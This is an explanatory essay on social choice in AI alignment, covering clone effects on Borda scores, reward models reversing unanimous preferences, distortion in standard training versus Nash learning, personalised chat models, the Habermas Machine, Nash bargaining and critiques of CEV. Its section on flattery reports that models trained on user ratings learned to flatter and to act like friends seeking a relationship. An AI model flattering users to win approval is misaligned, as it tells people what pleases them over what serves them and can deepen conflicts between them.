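Language models write many versions of the same answer, so a set of comparisons can easily contain near-copies. The number of versions depends on how developers sampled the answers, and adding more provides little information about what people want. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy can still substantially change the scores that standard training produces, however close the copy is.

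For example, suppose that 60% of people prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z, and X and Z are tied. Y wins with a Borda score of 0.575, against 0.55 for X. Now add a copy of X so similar that people choose between the two at random. X's score falls to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.533. Y's score falls further, to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.75)/3 = 0.517, because Y is now compared with both X and its copy. X now wins, although nobody's opinion has changed.

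As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how distinctive it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. X and its copy would then split one share between them, and Y would win again.

A would still lose in the earlier example with these weights, however. If A has a weight of ½ and B and C have ¼ each, B wins by 0.6 to 0.525, counting each answer as a tie with itself. The proof assumes that people choose almost at random between nearly identical answers, but in the example all 100 people prefer B to C. The weights also depend on how the designer measures similarity. Two answers that differ by the word "not" might be close together in the space even though their meanings are very different.

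Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Standard training scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, the scores for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The study used one prompt and no human annotators. Procaccia and colleagues designed it to show that the problem can happen, and they say it supports no conclusion about how common near-copies are in practice.

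### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

The Borda rule at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, then anyone who ranks B above a third answer also ranks A above it. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other answer, and it beats B directly, so it gets a higher Borda score.

This guarantee depends on being able to set each answer's score independently. A real reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from an answer's features using a limited set of parameters, which restricts the rankings it can produce. For example, if three answers have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2, and the score is a fixed multiple of that feature, the model can produce only two of the six possible rankings.

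*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that training can then rank a unanimously preferred answer below its rival. The proof covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and a broad class of losses that includes the standard one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one person. The numbers below follow that example.

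| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the person (½ × detail + warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The person slightly prefers the third answer to the second. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on warmth leaves less for detail. The first answer differs from the other two by about one unit of detail, so separating it from them reduces the model's loss most. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail and only about 0.004 on warmth. The third answer then scores about −0.01, below the second.

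Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, which the model spends on the comparisons that affect the loss most. Even if ordinary training sets no explicit limit, disagreement can limit the weights too. If some people like detail and others dislike it, a very large weight on detail, positive or negative, makes the loss very large for one group. When everyone prefers one option to another but the two differ only slightly in their features, the model can override that preference as it balances the larger disputes.

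Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail with just two features and three voters when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture the same for deeper networks and for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. For polynomials, their counterexamples grow with the degree, from 4 answers for degree 1 to 112 for degree 10. A flexible model could therefore respect unanimity on a particular dataset even though no fixed model does so on every dataset.

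Changing the data works better in theory. Each comparison has a direction, the mix of features by which the two answers differ, and a length, the size of the difference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity, even for pairs nobody has compared, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters want different things. Covering the directions evenly is not enough on its own. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight the data or collect more to cover the directions evenly.

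Even with this ideal dataset, the reward does not follow every majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two camps want different directions, a rule that always followed the majority would switch from one camp's preferred direction to the other's as soon as the second camp's support passed 50%, when a position in between might be better. They also think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they are a large group of people, who rarely agree completely.

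In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy measured how often these reversals occur. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. They repeatedly sampled 500 cases, described each statement with 768 features, and fitted linear rewards using both standard Bradley–Terry training and their own method, which adds a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference that the reward does not match by at least a small margin.

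| | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Training that penalises reversals | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second method shows that linear rewards could have respected most of these preferences, so limited parameters explain only a small part of the standard method's reversals. Some of the 22.71% may not be errors, since the Borda rule itself overrides majorities, as it did with A and B, but the 2.24% is harder to justify. The figures measure how well each reward fits the statements used to train it, and these are simple rewards built on fixed features. Large reward models, which learn their own features, might do better or worse.

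### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Even a method that avoided all these failures would still be limited to information about which answers people prefer, not how strongly they prefer them. Distortion measures how much welfare can be lost as a result. For a given population, the loss is expressed as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 3 means that people could end up with as little as a third of the average utility that the best policy would have given them.

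To calculate distortion, Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose with some randomness. A person chooses *y* over *z* with probability σ(*β* × the difference in utility), so a higher *β* means more consistent choices. If people choose their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time, *β* is about 4.6.

The randomness in people's choices helps because people choose more consistently when they care more. For example, members of the 51% bloc would each gain 0.1 units from persecuting a minority whose members would each lose 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bloc's gain is 0.001, so its members would choose persecution about 50.1% of the time, while the minority would choose it 1% of the time. Persecution would then get about 26% of the choices instead of 51%. However, this calculation assumes that everyone has the same *β* and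 the same scale. That interpersonal comparison may be wrong, since a careless annotator makes the same choices as one with a weak preference.

Even with this help, comparisons can fail to reveal the best answer. Suppose that about 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The smaller group chooses the special answer over any other 99% of the time, and the larger group does so 39% of the time. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for the others. But every pair of answers splits about 50–50 overall, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer, and with many answers to choose from, a method would almost certainly miss it.

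From populations like this one, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*))

if it receives one anonymous comparison from each person. This is 2.34 when *β* is 4.6, and close to *β*/2 when *β* is large. The table compares two methods with that limit.

| | Free to choose any answer | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
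| Best possible guarantee | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |
| Standard training | At least about *β*, at most on the order of *β*² | Can grow exponentially with *β* |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |

When *β* is 4.6, the upper limit for standard training in the first column is 2.34² = 5.5. The results for standard training also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

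The exponential figure comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the model can give. Suppose almost everyone values answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value *b* at 1 and the other answers at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, but the original model almost never writes *c*, so training can only choose between *a* and *b*. With *β* = 10, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, because the few people who value *b* almost always choose it. Standard training therefore picks *b*, which has an average utility of 0.0002, over *a*, whose average utility of 0.1 is 500 times higher.

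Standard training can be arbitrarily bad if developers choose the pairs in certain uneven ways. Gölz and colleagues warn that this may affect Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove their bounds for the worst possible population and do not estimate the loss in any real system. They leave open how standard training performs when annotators compare answers drawn from the original model, which would rule out the mismatch in the example.

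### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning does better because it never reduces the comparisons to one score per answer. It builds on a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses a lottery, meaning a probability for each answer. When one answer is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any rival lottery, the share of people who prefer the first is at least 50% on average.

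If one answer beats all the others by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the example with 100 people, it chooses A whether or not C is included. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery splits the probability among the answers. Suppose A beats B by 20 percentage points, B beats C by 40 and C beats A by 10. Each answer's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 4/7, B 1/7 and C 2/7. Against A, for instance, this lottery breaks even because it loses by 20 points when it draws B but wins by 10 when it draws C, which is twice as likely. Exact copies of an answer do not affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

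A language model can produce too many answers to list in a table of margins, so Nash learning treats whole policies as the players in a game. A policy scores a point when people prefer its answer to the other policy's. Developers train the model against versions of itself until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, the point at which no rival policy would beat it on average.

The proof of its guarantee is short. The best policy for average welfare is one of the possible rivals, so the Nash policy must win at least half of its contests with it. Gölz and colleagues show that the Nash policy's win rate against the best policy can exceed ½ by no more than

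*β* × (¼ × average utility of Nash policy − ℓ × average utility of best policy),

where ℓ = (σ(*β*) − ½)/*β*, or 0.107 when *β* is 4.6. Since the win rate is at least ½, this expression cannot be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 0.25/0.107 = 2.34 times the Nash policy's. The same argument works if both policies have to stay close to the original model, which is why the guarantee survives in the second column of the table. It applies to the exact equilibrium, however, and training a large model against itself only approaches one.

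A method can guarantee good average welfare and still produce an unfair result. When 55% of people consistently prefer A to every rival, Nash learning gives A to everyone, including the 45% who like it least, while standard training would have chosen the compromise. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower limit on distortion applies to both methods even when each person makes several comparisons, because the answer with the best average welfare sometimes loses to every other answer, and neither method favours such an answer. A method that tracked which comparisons came from the same person might be able to find the best one.

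## Modelling each person first and combining afterwards

In the earlier example, 55 out of 100 people ranked three answers A, B, C and the other 45 ranked them B, C, A. If the developer records who made each comparison, a system that models each person separately would find both rankings instead of merging them into one. If the answer is a private reply in a chat, the system can give A to the 55 and B to the 45, so everyone gets their first choice. If one answer has to serve all 100, the system still needs a rule for combining the rankings, but the designer can see that 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

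Developers usually have a few comparisons from each person and seldom a full ranking, so the value of modelling each person separately depends on how much those comparisons reveal about their preferences.

### What a second comparison reveals

Halpern and colleagues compare two answers. The first gives everyone a utility of 2, and the second gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, so a rule that adds utilities ranks them equally. A rule that multiplies them ranks the first higher, because for one person from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

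To apply the product rule, a system must know that the second answer divides people. One comparison per person cannot show this, because indifferent people choosing at random would produce the same even split. Ordinary reward-model training fits a model by optimising an average over the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that no method of this kind can reliably estimate how much people vary in the strength of their preference between two answers if the data don't show which annotator made each comparison, even with unlimited data.

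Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes fixed camps from random choices and shows how deep the division is. One answer is scored +1 and the other −1, and each person's two scores are multiplied together. With two fixed camps, the product is always 1. With random choices, it is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so it averages 0. If the members of two equal camps choose their own side 80% of the time, the average is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Saravanan and colleagues use this kind of covariance to measure lasting disagreement. The calculation assumes that people judge afresh the second time instead of repeating a choice they remember.

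Asking each person two different questions can reveal more. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's utility for a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features. Suppose the only features are detail and warmth. In one population, half the people like detail, half dislike it, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, half like warmth, half dislike it, and nobody cares about detail. Each person is asked twice which of two replies they prefer. In the first question, reply 1 is much more detailed than reply 2 and slightly warmer. In the second, reply 1 is much more detailed and slightly colder.

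| Population | Choose reply 1 in the first question | Choose reply 1 in the second question | Make the same choice in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over detail | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Divided over warmth | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The two populations differ only in the last column, which requires both answers from the same person. The difference matters because a very detailed reply would please half of the first population and annoy the other half, but the second population would not care. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in a population. A designer could then apply almost any welfare function, including one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the average.

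They also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. Think of each question as an arrow of length 1 showing how reply 1's features differ from reply 2's. A person chooses reply 1 whenever the arrow points less than 90° away from their own preferences. If the questions cover every direction evenly, the arrows that a person accepts are spread symmetrically around that person's preferences and average out to the same direction. Across the population,

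average preferences = (1/*c*) × average over all questions of (share choosing reply 1 × arrow),

where *c* depends only on the number of features and is 1/π when there are two.

This is compatible with Gölz and colleagues' finding that the best answer for average welfare can be impossible to detect from one anonymous comparison per person, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues let the designer ask about any mix of features, and they give everyone's set of weights the same overall length. When the options are spread evenly across the features, equal lengths have the same effect as variance normalisation, so people with more at stake get no extra influence.

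A designer can also ask one richer question instead of two simple ones. Ge and colleagues show that asking people whether they strongly prefer one reply can identify the whole distribution, if the designer controls how far apart the replies are. Halpern and colleagues describe similar results when people pick the best of three answers. They add that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

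All these results concern populations, not individuals. A designer setting one rule for a large building needs to know how opinion divides there, and two comparisons from each of a thousand residents might be enough to show this. A system that writes replies for Chloe needs more than two comparisons from her, because they provide very little information about her preferences.

### Statements for a whole group

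One way to get that evidence is to ask people to explain their views. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that did this for political questions. In groups of four or five, 3,211 people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model generated 16 draft statements from a group's opinions. A reward model then used each person's opinion separately to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions using a welfare function and showed the group the highest-scoring statement.

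The reward model was a single network trained on many people's ratings. It learned how a person's written opinion relates to what they agree with, so it could make predictions about a new person from one paragraph. But it was trained on comparisons within each person's own ratings, which do not show whether two people's scores mean the same thing. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the scores were comparable.

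More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those from a language model that had only been prompted. Most of this improvement came from training the language model on high-quality statements, which had an effect of 0.40 in a statistical model of the ratings. Modelling individuals, which let the system choose among drafts by predicted agreement, added only 0.12. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, but nobody had written those opinions as compromises.

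Group members took opposing sides on about half of the questions. In 40.8% of these cases, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Such a statement can still leave out what some members wanted. On the speed-limit question, one participant wanted lower limits in general, another wanted them in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The statement called the current limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution. It included the first participant's concern about pollution but neither request for lower limits.

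Bakker and colleagues also secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements were therefore tailored to the people whose opinions were included.

The choice of welfare function (sum, product or minimum) made no reliable difference to the statements' average ratings or to the ratings from the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the statements chosen by the sum already took minority views into account. This result may not hold when the options are fixed. A language model can draft many statements that most people find tolerable, but the shared home has only three rules to choose from, and the welfare function determines whether it gets parties at any hour or quiet after eleven.

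In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further with the Habermas Machine, which they tested with 5,734 participants. Participants criticised a draft statement, and the system revised it. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but sharing opinions alone did not have this effect. According to the abstract, the statements gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of appealing only to the majority.

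This is encouraging for minorities, but agreeing with a statement does little to protect them when the group has to act. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all endorse "the household should keep noise reasonable" and still disagree about every specific rule. A group can also become less divided because the minority gives way. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus statement as everyone's view and use it to justify decisions that the minority opposes. Publishing each member's rating next to the statement would make this harder.

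Relying on predicted ratings can also miss how conversation changes what people will accept. Ana might concede more to Chloe after they talk than her written opinion would suggest. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

### A different reply for each person

Most chat replies mainly affect the person who asked for them. A system can then write a different reply for each person, and it needs no combining rule:

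choose( infer(*E*₁) ) for the first person, …, choose( infer(*E*ₙ) ) for the last.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much people gain from this. They went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had contributed ratings to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. Three were versions of a small Llama model, and the fourth was a Llama model prompted with a description of the user.

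| Model | First reply chosen as the best of four | Rating after a conversation, compared with the base model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with no PRISM data | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, labelled by person | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The personalised model learned a set of shared components and a few weights for each person, because training a whole model for each person would require far more data than anyone provides. In a simplified example, if one component favoured brief, blunt replies and another favoured long, friendly ones, Ana's weights might lean towards the first and Chloe's towards the second. Each person's weighted mix of components becomes a short numerical code that the model processes before each message. The model also learned a generic code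 for users it had no data on.

Personalisation helped, but pooled training alone achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over the base model. The remaining gap of about 1.5 points was statistically significant in the ratings, but not when people ranked the four models after talking to them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share most of their preferences about chat replies. People with different preferences may also ask about different topics, which would let a pooled model adapt to the question without information about who asked it. Neither explanation would make pooling harmless in the shared home, where Ana and Chloe want opposite answers to the same question.

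Describing users in a prompt worked worse than not personalising at all. Prompts that listed only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for prompts that added a summary of the person's preferences and 65 for the personalised model. The prompted models wrote shorter replies, which explains much of the drop in ratings. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with more advanced models.

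Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real users did, but they picked the real participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their top-ranked model 69% of the time. Tests on simulated users may therefore show which method is better on average but not whether it suits individual users.

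### Sorting people into types

PRISM participants had supplied unusually rich data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform with many comparisons overall may still struggle to get repeated comparisons from the same user, and that one user's choices may reveal little about another's. Developers can respond by sorting people into groups and training one reward model per group. Halpern and colleagues say that the usual approach is to group people by demographics or by patterns in their choices.

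Treating groups differently can raise average welfare. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant to every student would raise average welfare by 9.2 points, because the poorer 20% would each gain 50 and the rest would each lose 1. Mentioning it only to the poorer students would raise average welfare by 10 points.

But mistakes in sorting can cancel the gain. If the system wrongly places a tenth of the poorer students in the richer group, the average gain falls to 9, which is less than the gain from telling everyone. Assigning each student to the most likely group is also a mistake when the stakes are so uneven. A student with a 40% chance of benefiting would never hear about the grant, although mentioning it is worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The system should therefore keep track of its uncertainty about each person and weigh how much harm each kind of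 error would do.

Grouping also leaves disagreement inside each group. If a building's system sorted residents by age, Chloe might be grouped with other people in their twenties, most of whom like parties. Training on their pooled comparisons would still favour the majority's preference over Chloe's.

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a method that needs neither groups nor annotators' names. It learns a collection of reward functions in which the share that scores one answer above another must match the share of annotators who prefer that answer. In the example with 100 people, everyone prefers B to C, and 55% prefer A to each of the others. The only rankings that fit these figures are A, B, C for 55% of people and B, C, A for the other 45%, so the method would recover both camps exactly.

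The method cannot always identify the right collection of reward functions from anonymous data. A collection divided over detail and one divided over warmth would both predict a 50–50 split on every question, so they would fit the data equally well. Even when the collection is right, it does not show which reward function belongs to Chloe.

A system can use such a collection by offering several replies. In the population divided over detail, any single reply has an average utility of zero, because one half loses whatever the other half gains. Offering one long reply and one short one lets each person take the one they like. The system could also draw a reward function at random each time and follow it. That preserves variety in tasks such as creative writing. For a decision that binds everyone, though, it amounts to random dictatorship, and it would never choose the compromise of quiet after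 eleven.

Keeping the reward functions separate also lets a designer change the combining rule later. Shapira and colleagues describe an algorithm that turns a complicated welfare function into a series of weighted sums, which are easier to optimise. They also build small sets of policies that come close to the best result under many rules. The people in charge can then compare what the policies do before choosing a rule.

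### Flattery and existing views

A more accurate model of what someone approves of can still serve that person badly. In the PRISM experiment, the two models trained on people's ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for flattery on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend seeking a relationship. Users rewarded both traits. Among replies of similar length, each extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.25 points higher. The corresponding increase for specific, concrete content was 4.88 points, so the training also taught the models something useful.

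Pooled training increased flattery too, so personalisation is not the only cause. Both models learned from judgments that people made straight after reading a reply, and flattery can be pleasant to read without benefiting the reader. Kirk and colleagues did not measure long-term effects, but they cite research in which flattery from AI made people behave less considerately towards others. In their own data, more flattery from either the user or the model predicted more from the other in the next turn.

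Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs. Suppose Ana asks her assistant whether Chloe is being oversensitive about noise, and Chloe asks hers whether Ana is selfish. If each assistant has learned to say what its user likes to hear, both women will be satisfied with the replies and less willing to compromise. A home system that later models each of them accurately will capture a deeper conflict than the one they started with.

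Developers could reduce this risk by personalising the length and tone of replies but not factual claims or judgments about other people. They could also rely on what users deliberately tell them. On average, participants in the PRISM experiment rated the acceptability of methods that learn from stated preferences and explicit ratings at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological profiles at 53. However, the models learned to flatter from explicit ratings, so developers would still need to limit what a system learns from users' answers.

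## Bargaining, vetoes and control over one's own affairs

A system that has modelled Ana, Ben and Chloe separately still has to give them one house rule. It could look for the deal they would reach by bargaining as equals, instead of adding up their utilities or counting their votes. Each of them can refuse an offer when bargaining, so the result depends on what each person would have without a deal.

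### The Nash product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who could both gain by cooperating, who knew each other's preferences and who bargained equally well. He measured each person's gain from the fallback point, which is what happens if bargaining fails, and he let the two agree on lotteries as well as on definite deals. He then assumed that:

- they never settle on a deal if another would be better for both of them
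- they gain equally if their positions are mirror images of each other
- if they would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it
- the units of each person's utility make no difference.

The only rule that fits these assumptions is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains. We can rescale each person's units so that this deal gives both of them a gain of 1. No other deal's gains can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery that mixed a little of that deal with the first would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the real deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the two gains never add up to more than 2. Under the first two assumptions, the two people would choose a gain of 1 each from that set. The real set is smaller but still contains that deal, so they choose it there too.

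In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a rule that added up utilities would leave it with Bill. The gains would then total 14 + 4 = 18 instead of 17, but their product would fall to 56.

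The same rule works for three people. If failing to agree is worth 0 to everyone in the shared home, quiet after eleven (Q) wins as before with a product of 180, while parties at any hour (P) and quiet all day (R) score 0. Rescaling Chloe's utilities does not change the winner. If the residents can follow different house rules on different days, they can do slightly better. With P on one day in six and Q on the others, Ana and Ben each average 6.67 and Chloe averages 4.17, which gives a product of 185.

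Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also selects a unique solution for two people. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could have gained. If Ben moved out, maximizing the Nash product would mean Q every day, worth 6 to Ana and 5 to Chloe. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would replace Q with R on one day in eleven, giving each of them 5.45 out of a possible 10.

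### What happens without a deal

The choice of fallback usually matters more than the choice between these solutions. The table shows which outcome maximizes the Nash product for the three residents under each of five fallbacks.

| If they fail to agree | Worth to Ana, Ben and Chloe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The household breaks up | 0, 0, 0 | Q on five days in six, otherwise P |
| The lease permits parties | 10, 10, 0 | P every day |
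| The lease requires quiet all day | 0, 0, 10 | R every day |
| A resident drawn by lot sets the rule | 6.67, 6.67, 3.33 | Q on 72% of days, otherwise P |
| Ana and Ben drum outside Chloe's door | 0, 0, −10 | P every day |

Under either lease, somebody already has their favourite rule and will reject everything else. Drawing lots favours Ana and Ben, because two of the three possible winners would choose parties. So they would refuse to have Q every day, which is worth only 6 to them.

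If the fallback is that Chloe gets drummed at, P gives her a gain of 10, so its product is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, while Q's is 6 × 6 × 15 = 540. Ana and Ben get their way because they can make Chloe's life worse, even if the drumming never happens. Nash excluded such cases by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Housemates can easily affect each other without consent, and a person in control of a powerful AI could do this to others on a vast scale.

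A designer who uses the Nash product therefore doesn't have to compare people's utilities, but does have to decide which fallback is fair. Accepting the drumming as the starting point would reward a threat, while ruling it out requires deciding what Chloe is entitled to before any bargaining begins.

### A parliament for humanity

The choice of fallback caused a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew and understood more. To settle disagreements, the version on Arbital uses a parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, and delegates who care a great deal about one decision can use most of their influence on it. In Yudkowsky's version, the delegates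 represent people. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then prevent it, since few other people would gain much from allowing it.

The delegates must negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, even though it won't. This gives even a majority a reason to compromise. The fallback in their negotiations is therefore a random dictator, with each person equally likely to control the AI.

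In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely think the AI should hurt all heretics as much as possible, and regard everyone else as a heretic. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. The other delegates must treat each such vote as a small chance of catastrophe, so they agree to a lesser punishment for certain. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse. The more harm the fanatics want to do, the more the others will concede to prevent it.

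Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital's page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would create an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, and the other 99% would create one worth +1. For a member of the 99%, the random dictator is then worth

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01.

Any deal worth more than −0.01 would leave that person better off, even one that gave the 1% the entire future as long as they hurt nobody. If the 1% were merely selfish and would leave everyone else with 0, the fallback would be worth 0.99, and the others would concede at most 0.01.

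The calculation gives the worst deal the 99% would accept, which may not be the deal they would get. Suppose 100 people, one of them malicious, bargain over how to use all the world's resources, and the Nash product counts each person separately. If hurting everyone is worth no more to the malicious person than having all the resources, they get only 2% of them. If it is worth 50 times as much, their fallback is as good to them as having half the resources, and they get 50.5%. Under this rule, the malicious person's power comes mainly from how strongly they hate others. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, because a method for deciding humanity's future should not reward people for hating others more.

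The same procedure does little harm in its original setting. It would be surprising if a person took seriously a moral theory that called for making another theory suffer, but among billions of people, some want to hurt others. The flaw was also easy to miss. Cederborg dates the parliamentary proposal to 2016, about seven years before the note appeared. Without the random dictator, the fanatics would lose their advantage, but any hostile majority could do as it liked.

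### A veto for everyone

Another response is to forbid anything that makes somebody worse off. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Davidad (2023) suggests letting everyone with a stake in an AI project submit their own requirements, then looking for a Nash bargain with a random dictator as the fallback. Replying to Cederborg, Davidad explained that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements, meaning changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligent AI. The dictator could not order the torture of heretics, because that would make them worse off.

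Davidad's rule is much stricter than the Pareto principle. It blocks a choice if even one person is worse off, whereas the Pareto principle requires a choice when everyone prefers it. Which proposals people can block depends on the baseline, the situation they compare each proposal with. If the residents of the shared home compare each house rule with the household breaking up, all three rules are permissible. If they compare each one with a lease that permits parties, Ana and Ben can veto both Q and R.

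Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that among billions of people, at least one would veto any given action. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no such AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the world's future. Bob considers Dave a heretic. Dave would veto any plan that punishes him and Bob would veto any plan that spares him, so together they block every plan, however much everyone else would gain.

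A commenter on the essay replied that people with ordinary hostility toward others can still make a deal. For example, nine heretics and one fanatic might share 20 new cakes. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he receives and loses a point for each cake a heretic receives. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets 11, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and everyone is better off. This is a good answer for people who would accept compensation, but no compensation would get Bob to agree. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking like Bob, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 99.97%.

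The commenter doubted that Bob's view would survive the extrapolation, since he might change his mind if he knew and understood more, and put the chance that people like Bob would rule out every Pareto improvement at about 20%. Cederborg thinks Bob's kind of moral outrage could easily survive, because it does not depend on a factual mistake or a long chain of reasoning. Nobody can test what extrapolation would do to such people, so there is little evidence for either estimate. However, a designer who relied on the veto would need every one of them to change their minds.

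The commenter proposed comparing each action with a different baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing. This could answer Bob's particular objection to the AI's existence, because the AI exists in the baseline too. Doing nothing is also always permissible, since it leaves everyone as they are in the baseline. But Cederborg imagines someone who does not mind an AI that never acts but is outraged by one that acts without punishing heretics. That person would veto every action that spared Dave, and Dave would veto every action that punished him.

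Even a terrible baseline might leave no improvement that everyone would accept. Suppose that without an agreement, everyone would feel as if they were on fire. Two fanatics with different religions could still block every rescue if each refused to let any heretic's life improve and everyone was a heretic according to at least one of the two religions.

Two people can also block each other even when neither is cruel. In another of Cederborg's examples, ancient Egyptian builders took the stones of one temple to make a second, which later fell too. Intef thinks a powerful AI must use the stones to restore the older temple, and Ahmose thinks it must restore the newer one. Either wish would be easy to grant on its own, and hardly anyone else would mind. But if both men would rather lose the stones in an accident than see an AI rebuild the wrong temple, no use of the stones is a Pareto improvement.

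When permissible deals do exist, they can be terrible for people who have no veto. Suppose the only people with a veto are a fanatic who considers half of humanity heretics and an altruist who wants people's lives to go well on average. Both could accept a plan that made half of humanity much better off and the other half much worse off.

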